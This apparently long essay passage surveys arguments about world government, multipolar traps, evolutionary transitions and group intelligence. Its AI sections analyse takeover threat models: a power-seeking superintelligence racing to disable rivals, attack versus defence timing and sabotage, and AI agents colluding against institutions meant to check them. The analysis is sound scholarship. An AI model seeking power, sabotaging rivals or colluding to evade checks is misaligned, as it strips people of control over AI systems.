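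The argument also supports less than a government of everything. It calls for the ability to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. A federation with a few strong powers could do this and leave the rest to its members. (So could one dominant superpower, which Bostrom accepts would satisfy the argument in theory, even if its methods were not fully legitimate.)

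Even people with good intentions can cause trouble if any one of them can act alone, a danger Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a hundred scientists independently consider whether to publish a dangerous discovery, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 63%. If they had to follow a majority vote, the chance would be practically zero. So the jury theorem's optimistic result for groups depends on the group following its majority vote.

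### Multipolar traps

In a multipolar trap, competition makes everyone give up something they all value. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) popularized the idea and named the force behind such traps after Moloch, a god to whom people were said to sacrifice children. *Notes From Moloch*, a summary of the essay, gives examples such as arms races, degrees that people need only because other applicants have them, and families that need a second income to keep up with families that already have one.

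Suppose two bakers each earn 100 a week and value a free Sunday at 20. If one opens on Sundays, that baker takes 30 of the other's sales.

| | Second baker closes on Sunday | Second baker opens on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **First baker closes on Sunday** | 120 each | First 90, second 130 |
| **First baker opens on Sunday** | First 130, second 90 | 100 each |

Each baker gains 10 by opening on Sunday, whatever the other does. So both open, their sales return to 100 each, and they lose their free Sunday. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trap it can happen repeatedly. The bakers might next use cheaper flour or stop training apprentices, until they have nothing left to give up. This can happen even if the bakers aren't greedy, because if those who stay closed go bankrupt, only those who open will remain.

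A law that closes all bakeries on Sunday solves the problem, as long as customers can't buy their bread in another country. Alexander argues that, similarly, an authoritarian state could ban ruinous competition at home but would probably lose to foreign rivals that allowed it. He concludes that humanity's best hope is a "Gardener", a power over everyone that optimises for human values.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people can escape many traps if they are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. Someone who cares 5% as much about others as about themselves will give up a gain that harms others only if the total harm is more than twenty times the gain. That is common when the harm falls on thousands of people, as with a factory that poisons a river. But when a baker opens, they gain 10 and the other baker loses 30, so a baker will stay closed only if they care at least a third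 as much about the other's welfare as about their own. The reply also does not help if competition replaces the 95% selfish with the completely selfish.

### Kant's warning

Immanuel Kant considered a world state in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he accepted that independent neighbouring states are always in danger of war, but preferred them to a "universal monarchy" in which one power has absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the beginnings of anything good, and then collapse into anarchy.

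Kant wanted a peace that rests on a balance between lively competitors. He thought even a "race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent, because a constitution can make selfish people keep each other in check. This is a reason for optimism about having many powers, but Kant's devils live under enforced laws, and states do not.

Kant wrote that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals did, and form a state of nations that would grow to include everyone. Because states refuse to do this, he proposed a voluntary league that would prevent wars without ruling its members, though he admitted that war could still break out at any time.

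Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that Kant rejected only a world state created by force, although many readers have concluded that he rejected world government altogether, and John Rawls cited him as an authority against it. Individuals without any law gain a legal order when they are forced into a state. But states already have laws, and some protect their citizens' rights. If the strongest state forces the others to join, it may destroy those rights, and it takes away the citizens' power to govern themselves even if its laws are good. On this reading, a league is the first step towards a federation that states may later choose to join.

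Kant's fear that laws weaken with distance may matter less today, since a government can now watch and communicate with people anywhere. The despotism he warned of might then be less likely to collapse, which would make it worse.

### When the only government is wrong

When a state has a ruinous economic policy, its people can emigrate or copy what works abroad, and other states may overtake it or intervene. Bostrom points out that none of this can rescue a bad singleton, because there is nothing outside it. If its surveillance is also good enough to prevent rebellion, the mistake may be permanent. A good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders, but only for as long as it chose to maintain them.

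Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of falling to a murderous ideology. With one world government, the chance of a disaster everywhere is 10%. With ten independent governments, the chance that all of them fall is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one falls is 65%. Having many governments is therefore much safer if the others can contain a bad one, and more dangerous if one bad government can destroy the world. But ideologies spread across borders, so the real chance that all ten fall would be much higher.

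Bostrom's two arguments conflict. The possibility of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, strengthens the case for governing every part of the world. But a single power could also make a permanent error, which makes it more important that people have somewhere else to go. Which risk matters more depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

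### One superintelligence or several

The same question arises for AI. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a single superintelligence is to end up in control if someone builds at least one AI system that plans strategically and seeks power. They call this the polarity problem.

"One Mind or Many" argues that several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of having goals compatible with human interests. If one takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are a great many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to survive as junior members of a coalition, as small states do.

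This conclusion holds only if the systems' goals are largely independent. If every developer uses the same training methods, the 10% may be the chance that those methods work, so nearly all the systems would be safe or nearly all would be dangerous. Many systems would then offer little more protection than one. Even if a tenth of the systems were friendly, they might not be able to protect people from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a long conflict among AI systems could cause civilian casualties, and they call their preference for several systems tentative.

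Their model of which outcome to expect starts with an AI system that knows it is the first and wants to disable any rival. A second system starts later and tries to protect itself. Let L be the second system's delay, A the time the first needs to prepare an attack, and D the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system wins if

A < L + D

The time each system needs to become powerful does not affect the outcome, because the model assumes it is the same for both. If an attack takes 30 days, the delay is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the second system is ready on day 18 and survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the delay is 60, the attack succeeds before the second system can defend itself.

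Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attack will be quicker than defence, at least at first. If a computer system has a hundred security flaws and each side has time to find one, there is a 99% chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender has not repaired. If the defender can find and repair 95, that chance falls to 5%. Heavy investment may therefore shift the advantage to the defence. More developers would also shorten the delay between the first system and the second.

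The model has only one attacker and one defender, but a leader that can beat any single rival may still lose to several at once. The leader also needs time to turn greater intelligence into control of the world. If it takes months to train each new generation of AI, a lead of a few months allows only one or two rounds of self-improvement before others catch up. These considerations favour a world with several powerful AI systems, unless one of them finds a very fast way to improve itself or to sabotage the rest.

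A world with many powers would allow some trial and error. If the first powerful system has bad goals but cannot take over, developers can learn from it and build better ones, whereas with a singleton they have to succeed the first time. A close race makes a world with many powers more likely, but it also creates a multipolar trap in which each developer is tempted to spend less time on safety.

Competition might also gradually weaken systems that start with good goals. Suppose one AI system reinvests all its income and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of its income on helping people and grows by 9%. After a century the first would be 2.5 times as large as the second, and after five centuries almost 100 times as large. The second system could keep up by reinvesting everything now and helping people later, but people alive now would go without its help.

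### How many people should hold power?

A separate question is how many people's values should shape the future. This number can be large even in a singleton, since a million people with equal power could all be citizens of one world federation. *The value of moral diversity* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, uses simple models to estimate the best number. The concern behind the models is that AI could help a small group seize power, or could concentrate wealth among owners of capital.

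The main model has three types of powerholder. Altruists, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want just as much of the universe for something incompatible, such as empty space or copies of themselves. Easygoers, by far the largest group, want a good life in our galaxy and hardly care about the rest.

These differences make moral trade possible, an exchange between people with different values that leaves each better off by their own values. Suppose an altruist and an easygoer each own 5 nearby star systems and 500 distant ones. The easygoer cares only about the nearby ones, and the altruist values all of them equally. If they swap the altruist's 5 nearby systems for the easygoer's 500 distant ones, the easygoer has 10 useful systems instead of 5, and the altruist has 1,000 instead of 505. An altruist and a rival cannot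 make this trade, because both want the distant systems.

The model therefore assumes that altruists and rivals buy up the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. The value of the future is the altruists' share, so it is 0.75 with three altruists and one rival, and 0 with no altruists.

Suppose that altruists and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people. A random group of N powerholders includes at least one of either type with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0002)ᴺ. When it does, the altruists' share is one half on average, because the two types are equally common. The expected value is therefore

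0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.0002)ᴺ)

Forethought then adds destroyers, who would ruin everything if they could, for example by starting a physical process that destroys the universe. If there is even one, the value is 0, so the formula has to be multiplied by the chance that there are none. The following figures are not Forethought's own but a calculation from its model, with 1 destroyer per 100,000 people chosen for illustration:

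| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Without destroyers, adding powerholders helps until the group is almost certain to include an altruist or a rival, and after that it makes no difference on average. With destroyers, the best number in this example is about 15,000, because a larger group gains little from another altruist and is more likely to include someone who ruins everything.

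The best number depends heavily on the rates, which nobody knows. Forethought puts the share of altruists anywhere from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million, and its "wild guess" for destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. If altruists and rivals were each 1 in a million and destroyers still 1 in 100,000, the best number would rise to about 91,000, but the expected value would be only 0.03. Forethought also thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much, since the others would probably see the danger and prevent it, so it gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of diversity.

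### Goods that everyone values a little

If rivals were common, a lone altruist would achieve very little. With 1 altruist in 10,000 and 1 rival in 10, the altruists' share would be about a thousandth. A large group might still do well if its members shared even a weak value.

Suppose that each person cares mostly about a private project but also a little about reducing suffering. A unit of spending on the private project is worth 1 to that person, and a unit spent on reducing suffering, by anyone, is worth m. Nobody will pay for the shared good alone, because they would give up 1 to get m. But if all N people agree to pay one unit each, everyone gives up 1 and gets N × m. The deal is worth making if N × m is at least 1, or

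N ≥ 1/m

If m is 0.001, a hundred people would each get back 0.1 for every unit they paid, a thousand would each get back 1, and five thousand would each get back 5. Forethought calls such things moral public goods. It guesses that m could lie anywhere between 1 and one in a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. If so, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders, up to about a million, makes roughly the same number of new deals possible.

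The deal can fail even when the condition is met. Each person would gain most if the others paid and they did not, so someone has to enforce the deal, which is another argument for a government over all of them. People may also prefer a deal among fewer people. Suppose there are ten people from each of ten countries, and each person values spending on their own country's glory at 0.8 and on the shared good at 0.05. A deal among compatriots returns 8 per unit, while a deal among all hundred returns 5.

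Powerholders might also improve each other's values. A lone dictator may hear only from people and AI systems that always agree. Forethought thinks that most of the benefit of honest disagreement comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. A larger group, up to about ten thousand, is also more likely to include someone who will use AI to search unusual moral views for ideas the others have missed.

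Forethought combines these models and estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000. It concludes that a coup by a handful of people would be especially harmful compared with a more gradual concentration of wealth among many.

The range assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random from the world's population. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. A thousand employees of one AI company might add little more diversity than a few of them, just as copies of one model add little to a vote. The main model also measures the future by a single set of values, those its author would endorse on reflection, and assumes that twice as many resources are always twice as good. It assigns almost no value to a peaceful galaxy full of contented easygoers. Someone who thinks such a galaxy would achieve most of what matters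 has much less reason to care about finding a rare altruist, and more reason to worry about war.

Even a million powerholders would leave out more than 99.9% of the people alive today. Forethought does not recommend concentrating power this much. It sets aside the unfairness of concentrated power and the likelihood that coups put the wrong people in charge, and it thinks the best number of powerholders, all things considered, is higher than its models suggest.

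## Evidence from evolution and the history of societies

There has never been a world government, so arguments about it rely largely on invented cases. Evolution provides real cases in which many competing units came to act as one. Every animal, for example, descends from single cells that lived and reproduced on their own.

### From many individuals to one

Biologists call it a major transition when units that could reproduce independently join a larger individual and can then reproduce only as part of it. Genes joined to form genomes, simple cells merged into the complex cells that plants and animals have, some of those cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the idea famous in a 1995 book.

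In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for a completed transition. Members must need the group to reproduce, and conflict among them must be so low that one can treat the group as a single individual. Honeybee colonies meet both conditions, while humans meet neither. Social aphids fail the first because their queens can still breed without helpers. *Melipona* bees fail the second because too many of them try to become queens.

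### Relatives and single cells

Relatedness explains much of why members of a group stop competing. A gene that makes an animal help others can spread if the others carry copies of it. A young termite whose parents mate only with each other is as closely related to its siblings as it would be to its own offspring (0.5, on a scale where 1 means genetically identical), so it passes on more of its genes by staying home whenever it can raise more siblings than offspring. If its mother took a new mate each time, its siblings would be half-siblings, related by 0.25, and it would have to raise more than two of them for each offspring it gave up. West and colleagues report that insect colonies with workers evolved only in species whose queens had a single mate for life or reproduced without sex.

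The cells of a body are even more closely related, because they all descend from one cell, such as a fertilised egg. Their relatedness is 1, so a skin cell loses nothing if an egg cell reproduces in its place. The single-cell stage also limits selfish mutations. If one arises in a body, offspring that grow from a single cell carry it either in every cell, which leaves no other cells to exploit, or in none. Slime mould cells, by contrast, live separately until conditions get harsh and then crawl together, so unrelated cells can join and cheat. No group that forms this way has completed a major transition.

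Unrelated partners can also merge if they can only reproduce together. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that another cell took in. Animals usually inherit them only from their mothers, so a mother's mitochondria are passed on only if she has offspring. Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, contrast this with a crustacean that destroys a fish's tongue and takes its place. The fish and the crustacean reproduce separately, and the crustacean damages the fish's tissue and slows its growth.

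### Division of labour

Once a group exists, its members may gain by specialising. Suppose two cells each divide one unit of effort between two tasks, and a cell's output on a task is the square of its effort. If both cells split their effort evenly, the pair produces 0.5 units on each task. If each cell does one task, the pair produces 1 unit on each. But if output is the square root of effort, splitting gives 1.41 units on each task and specialising gives only 1. Specialisation therefore helps when a task becomes more efficient as a cell puts more effort into it. It also helps when the tasks interfere with each other. In some bacteria, certain cells capture nitrogen while others use sunlight to make food, because making food this way usually releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme needed to capture nitrogen.

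Specialisation can also make individuals unable to leave their group. In some termite species, queens can no longer feed their young and workers can no longer reproduce. West and colleagues say that biologists have hardly studied why animals permanently lose such abilities.

### Honeybees that police each other

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. This creates a conflict over whose sons the colony will raise. A worker is related by 0.5 to her own sons, by 0.25 to the queen's sons, by 0.375 to a full sister's sons and by 0.125 to a half-sister's sons. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, only a tenth of the other workers are full sisters, so a worker's average relatedness to their sons is

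0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.15

Each worker therefore does best if the colony raises her own sons, but she does better if it raises the queen's sons than those of other workers. So the workers destroy each other's eggs. According to West and colleagues, they do this so effectively that a worker gains little by trying to reproduce. The bees have solved a prisoner's dilemma without a ruler, by policing one another.

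Relatedness may not be the whole explanation. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence that workers also police each other because egg-laying makes the colony less efficient. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* found that workers of one ant species destroy each other's eggs only once the colony is large, although they are just as related in small colonies. Efficiency doesn't easily explain this difference either, because egg-laying would harm a small colony most. But workers in small colonies seem to lay almost no eggs, so there may be nothing to police.

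Policing can also come too late. In *Melipona* bees, 5–14% of females develop into queens, far more than the colony needs. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* describes how workers kill surplus queens soon after they emerge. By then, the colony has fed them and lost the workers they could have become.

West and colleagues doubt that policing has driven many transitions. Each increase in policing usually brings a smaller benefit than the last, so evolution tends to stop before removing all competition. Honeybees, for example, began policing after close relatedness had already produced a colony.

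Biologists disagree about how much conflict there was when bodies and insect colonies first evolved. In 2022 Jacobus Boomsma argued that it played almost no part in the origin of either. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees about bodies but not about colonies. A worker who replaces the queen gets offspring instead of siblings, and the two are equally related to her. But the queen then gets grandchildren (relatedness 0.25) instead of offspring (0.5), and the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. Early colonies were small, so a worker had a fair chance of taking over.

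### Cancer

Cancer shows how conflict can return even among cells that began as identical copies. As a body grows, its cells divide and accumulate mutations. If a mutation makes a cell divide without limit, its descendants crowd out other cells. The fastest-dividing cells outcompete the others within the body, even though a cancer that cannot infect other animals dies with the body it kills.

Animals have evolved defences that slow cancers, and the single-cell stage keeps most cancers out of the next generation. But a large body needs these defences throughout its life, because every new cell is another chance for a harmful mutation.

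### Cooperation and conflict on separate scales

The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann measure cooperation and conflict on separate scales, and define an organism as a unit with high cooperation and very low conflict among its parts. *What is an organism?* divides groups into four types. The honeybee colony in this table is their example of an organism, and the other examples are illustrations.

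| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **High cooperation** | Organism: a honeybee colony | Society: a company whose staff compete for promotion |
| **Low cooperation** | Simple group: cows grazing in a field | Competitors: two dogs fighting over a bone |

A group can have high levels of both cooperation and conflict because its members may work together on most things and fight over the rest. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, queens and workers share an interest in finding food and removing waste, but they disagree about how many males and females to raise. Cooperation can even increase conflict by creating something worth fighting over, as when a company's success makes its top job more valuable. A team's good results are therefore weak evidence that its members have stopped competing.

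*Contextual organismality* objects that plotting a group as a single point on such a graph treats it as fixed, when its circumstances may push it towards more or less conflict. Queller and Strassmann also argued in *Beyond society* (2009) that an organism doesn't need a single-cell stage, and that its parts don't have to be closely related or even touch. By their definition, a scattered team of unrelated agents could be an organism if its members cooperated fully and hardly ever fought.

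### The collective brain

Human societies have grown to millions of people without close relatedness or sterile workers. Knowledge that no single person could have worked out helps hold them together. According to the collective-brain hypothesis, technical progress depends on the number of people and how much contact they have, because a larger network produces more ideas and loses fewer of them.

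The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania as a test case in 2004. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia thousands of years earlier, leaving a small population, and its people later stopped making bone tools. In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person. The most common result is worse than the original by α, but results vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass their teacher. With N learners, the average change in skill per generation is

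−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is 5 and β is 1, skill falls by about 0.5 per generation in a population of 50 and rises by about 2.5 in a population of 1,000. Skill declines in populations below about 83 people, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

The model depends on strong assumptions. One is that learners can recognise and copy the best person. Another, discussed in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, is that very good results are unusually common. Under that assumption, every tenfold increase in population in the example adds 2.3 to the change in skill. With an ordinary bell curve of the same spread, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only about 0.9, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.8. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population also matters much less under a different definition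 of a technology's complexity.

The Tasmanian evidence is disputed as well. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review noting that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including canoes and clothes. In the same study, people built paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Over successive generations, flight distances improved only when people saw the work of one participant, possibly because several planes were too much to remember.

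Comparisons of living and recent societies have also produced mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers have not always found this. Even where the pattern holds, larger populations may be partly a result of better tools, since better tools can feed more people.

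Contact between groups may matter as much as the number of people. If two isolated groups each have ten different inventions, each group can form 45 pairs from its own, for a total of 90. If the groups meet, their twenty inventions can form 190 pairs. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models this process, with migrants bringing separate sets of ideas together. The gain depends on the groups first developing different inventions, so constant contact could reduce it, as it did in Zollman's models of scientists.

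### Will AI's next leap be social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply this history to AI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, and think the idea of a single machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that nobody in them fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the whole economy.

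Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step, since language models learn from what people have written, and some seem to reason by simulating a debate. An agent with a hard task can already copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and the copies can do the same. They expect billions of people to work with even more AI agents in changing groups. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, likewise suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents.

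Part of the historical argument supports the importance of individual intelligence. Evans and colleagues note that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, but the research they cite links larger groups to larger brains. If living together favoured cleverer individuals, social life and better brains developed together. Group living alone is also not enough to produce writing, since chimpanzees live in groups and have never invented it.

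A social path to superintelligence would not rule out a singleton. A company could run a million AI agents that argue, specialise and check each other's work, and still decide what they are all used for. Evans and colleagues warn that fear of a single mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist, but some of those policies would also apply to a single owner of many agents.

### Institutions for AI agents

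Evans and colleagues also conclude that a common way of making AI safe cannot scale to billions of agents. Developers align a model (make it behave as people want) by having people rate its answers and training it to give answers they prefer, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, which relies on roles and rules. A courtroom, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into such institutions as into the agents themselves.

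They also want AI systems with different values to check each other. A labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court's AI might review a risk assessment by the government's AI. People would still hold some of the roles.

Institutions could help where training is imperfect, since a court can restrain a selfish lawyer without making the lawyer kind. But someone has to enforce the rules, and a court is not much use if the judge and both lawyers make the same mistake, as copies of one model often do. Honeybee policing works because most workers gain from it, whereas AI agents might gain more by colluding. So institutions are useful in addition to training individual models, but it would be risky to rely on them instead.

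### Holme's reply

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly but sceptical reply, the network scientist Petter Holme (2026) points out that groups can also make people stupider, and gives public debates about AI as an example. Science now produces less per unit of effort, which Holme takes as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with size. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity this far, and collective stupidity now balances it. In that case, neither people nor societies of AI agents would get much further.

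Holme offers this only as a possibility. Science may also be slowing because researchers made the easier discoveries first, and AI systems have continued to make discoveries since Holme wrote. The more important objection is that Holme argues from analogies with human society while wanting people to stop doing so, as Holme admits. AI agents started out as models of people, but commercial pressure may soon make them very different. Holme also warns against trusting promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. Three members of a research team at Google wrote the original essay.

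### Survivors and copies

The groups alive today are a selected sample. Bourke notes that if conflict drove a lineage to extinction, nobody can observe it now. Suppose 1,000 groups formed, conflict destroyed 900 of them, and all 100 survivors police their members. The survivors would look the same whether only those 100 ever had policing, in which case it worked every time, or all 1,000 had it, in which case it failed nine times out of ten. Biologists can partly reduce this problem by studying living species that never completed a transition, such as slime moulds. Historians have a similar problem, because they know much more about Rome than about alliances that collapsed before anyone wrote about them.

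Evolution selects for reproduction, not for intelligence, safety or a good life. Fungi and red algae completed major evolutionary transitions without becoming intelligent. A honeybee colony may be very successful, but we can't infer from this whether it is better to be a honeybee than a solitary bee.

AI agents differ from animals in ways that affect all these comparisons. *After AGI*, a summary of a report by Google DeepMind, notes that people could copy, pause and speed up digital minds, and make them share experience directly. In Henrich's model, perfect copying would make α zero, so even the smallest group would never lose a skill. Larger groups would still have more chances to improve a skill, but one of the main reasons humans need large populations would no longer apply.

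Copying doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. Identical cells cooperate because they pass on the same genes, but identical AI agents will still compete if they work for rival hospitals. Copies with separate memories may also become different from each other, as cells do when they mutate. Their developer could restart them all from one saved version, much as each new animal grows from a single egg. This would remove any changes that had caused conflict between them, but also everything they had learned separately, unless the developer had saved it elsewhere.

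## Experiments with human groups

Historians mostly see the groups that survived, but experimenters can assign people to groups at random and also observe the groups that fail. Most of these experiments involve students or online workers who have never met and who spend at most a few hours together.

### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common "general intelligence". In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups show the same pattern. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and other tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.28. A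 factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain a set of correlations, found one factor that accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, while the next accounted for only 18%. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the corresponding figures were 44% and 20%.

The factor also predicted how well groups did on later tasks. At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer. The groups' scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the factor. Their correlations with the members' average intelligence (0.18) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.13) were weaker and not statistically significant. In the second study, the final task was to design a building, and the correlation with the factor was lower, at 0.28.

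Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes and shared the talking more evenly. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eye test.

The 43% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest factor would account for at least 20% of the variation even if the five tasks were unrelated. If every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.28, it would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, which is almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. With ten such tasks, it would account for only 35%. A few groups that hardly tried could also produce correlations like these, since they would do badly on every task.

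*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes an earlier reanalysis of six samples and reviews attempts to replicate the original finding of a general factor. In the reanalysis, Credé and Howardson concluded that the data did not support a general factor with much influence across a wide range of tasks. All the replications by Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded, while all the independent ones had failed at least in part. Across 857 groups, the factor's correlation with later tasks was 0.26, half what it had been for checkers.

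In the same year, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*. They again found strong support for a general factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation, with an average correlation of 0.27 between tasks. A result from this many groups makes it unlikely that the original finding was an accident of small samples. But Woolley was one of the researchers, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that the analysis covered only the team's own studies and left out published work with other tests, most of which contradicts the finding. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one and resembled a common division of individual intelligence into knowledge and reasoning. With so few groups, this is not strong evidence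 for two factors.

### How much the members' ability matters

Across Woolley's two studies, the factor correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

The choice of tasks probably explains part of this disagreement. Bates and Gupta used word and pattern puzzles much like those in IQ tests, while Woolley's tasks included typing a text together and planning a shopping trip. Random groups also differ less in average IQ than individuals do. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of about 8.7, which makes the effect of ability harder to detect. A company that could hire three very able people would raise a group's average ability by more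 than these experiments usually test.

In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) chose groups according to their members' abilities. They first tested 1,200 online workers on reading emotions from people's eyes and on a puzzle about assigning students to rooms, in which each student valued the rooms differently and some refused to live near each other. They then formed groups of three, including some in which everyone was skilled at the puzzle or everyone was good at reading emotions, and analysed the scores of 196 groups on new versions of the puzzle. Average skill at the puzzle was nearly twelve times as important for predicting a group's score as the ability to read emotions, and about five times as important as differences in skill within the group.

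These results are compatible with Woolley's. Skill at assigning rooms predicts how well a group will assign rooms much better than a general intelligence test would, whereas Woolley was trying to predict performance on many different tasks. And even the best of a hundred statistical models, which used 19 facts about each group, explained only 45% of the variation.

Riedl and colleagues found that the best predictor of the general factor was how a group worked together, which included how much effort members made and whether the group gave each job to the person who was good at it. Individual skill came second. The researchers recorded how groups worked together during the same tasks that measured the factor, which gave this predictor an advantage over any measured beforehand. It also depends on individual skill, because a group can only use the skills its members have.

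### Groups and their best members

To test whether a group can beat its best member, experimenters often compare the result of a group of three with the best result from three people working separately. This is a hard test for the group, because the experimenters pick the best individual result in hindsight.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found a task on which groups do better than the best individuals. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), he and his colleagues gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, the students proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, and then guessed what one or more letters stood for. They aimed to crack the code in as few trials as possible. Simple sums such as A + B reveal little, but the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so asking for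 the sum of all ten letters reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5.

ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* reports that groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. Groups of five did no better than groups of three, and pairs only matched the better of two individuals. Wiley and Jensen's *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals on puzzles in which letters stand for numbers.

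Such puzzles suit groups because a member who finds the answer can prove it to the others. Laughlin called these answers demonstrable. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the person who found it needs the time and motivation to explain it. Suppose three people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem. If anyone who solves it can convince the others, the group succeeds 66% of the time. If nobody can prove the answer and the majority decides, at least two people must find it, so the group succeeds only 22% of the time, which is worse than one person alone.

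An earlier experiment shows the difference within a single task. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked groups of four and sets of four people working alone to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups were as good as the best individual at rejecting rules that contradicted the examples, but only as good as the second-best at finding the correct rule. Any member can demonstrate that a rule contradicts an example, but when several rules fit the same examples, the member who has the right one cannot prove it.

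Judgements about the future are harder still to demonstrate. *Effort and Performance* cites studies in which mutual funds run by teams did no better than those run by individuals, and sometimes did worse. (AI teams can have the same weakness: those in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) matched their average member on several tasks from human psychology, but not their best.)

A group's advantage over individuals also depends on the difficulty of the task. Almaatouq and colleagues also compared groups with individuals on the room puzzle. Knowledge at Wharton's *Are teams better than individuals at getting work done* reports that on complex versions the groups worked as quickly as the fastest individual and were more efficient than any individual, but that they had no such advantage on simple ones. Efficiency here means the score divided by the elapsed time, which doesn't account for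 the cost of paying three people instead of one.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups should have their greatest advantage when each member knows something the others don't. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) with groups of four students who had to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had the most good qualities, but in some groups the experimenters created what psychologists call a hidden profile by dividing these qualities among the members, so that each saw only a few.

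In a simplified version, Ann has eight good qualities and Ben has four. All four group members know Ben's four, but each knows only two of Ann's, with no overlap between members. Each member therefore starts out preferring Ben, four to two. If they pool what they know, Ann wins eight to four.

When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% when the information was divided among the members. Discussion hardly helped, although the members could have told each other everything they had read.

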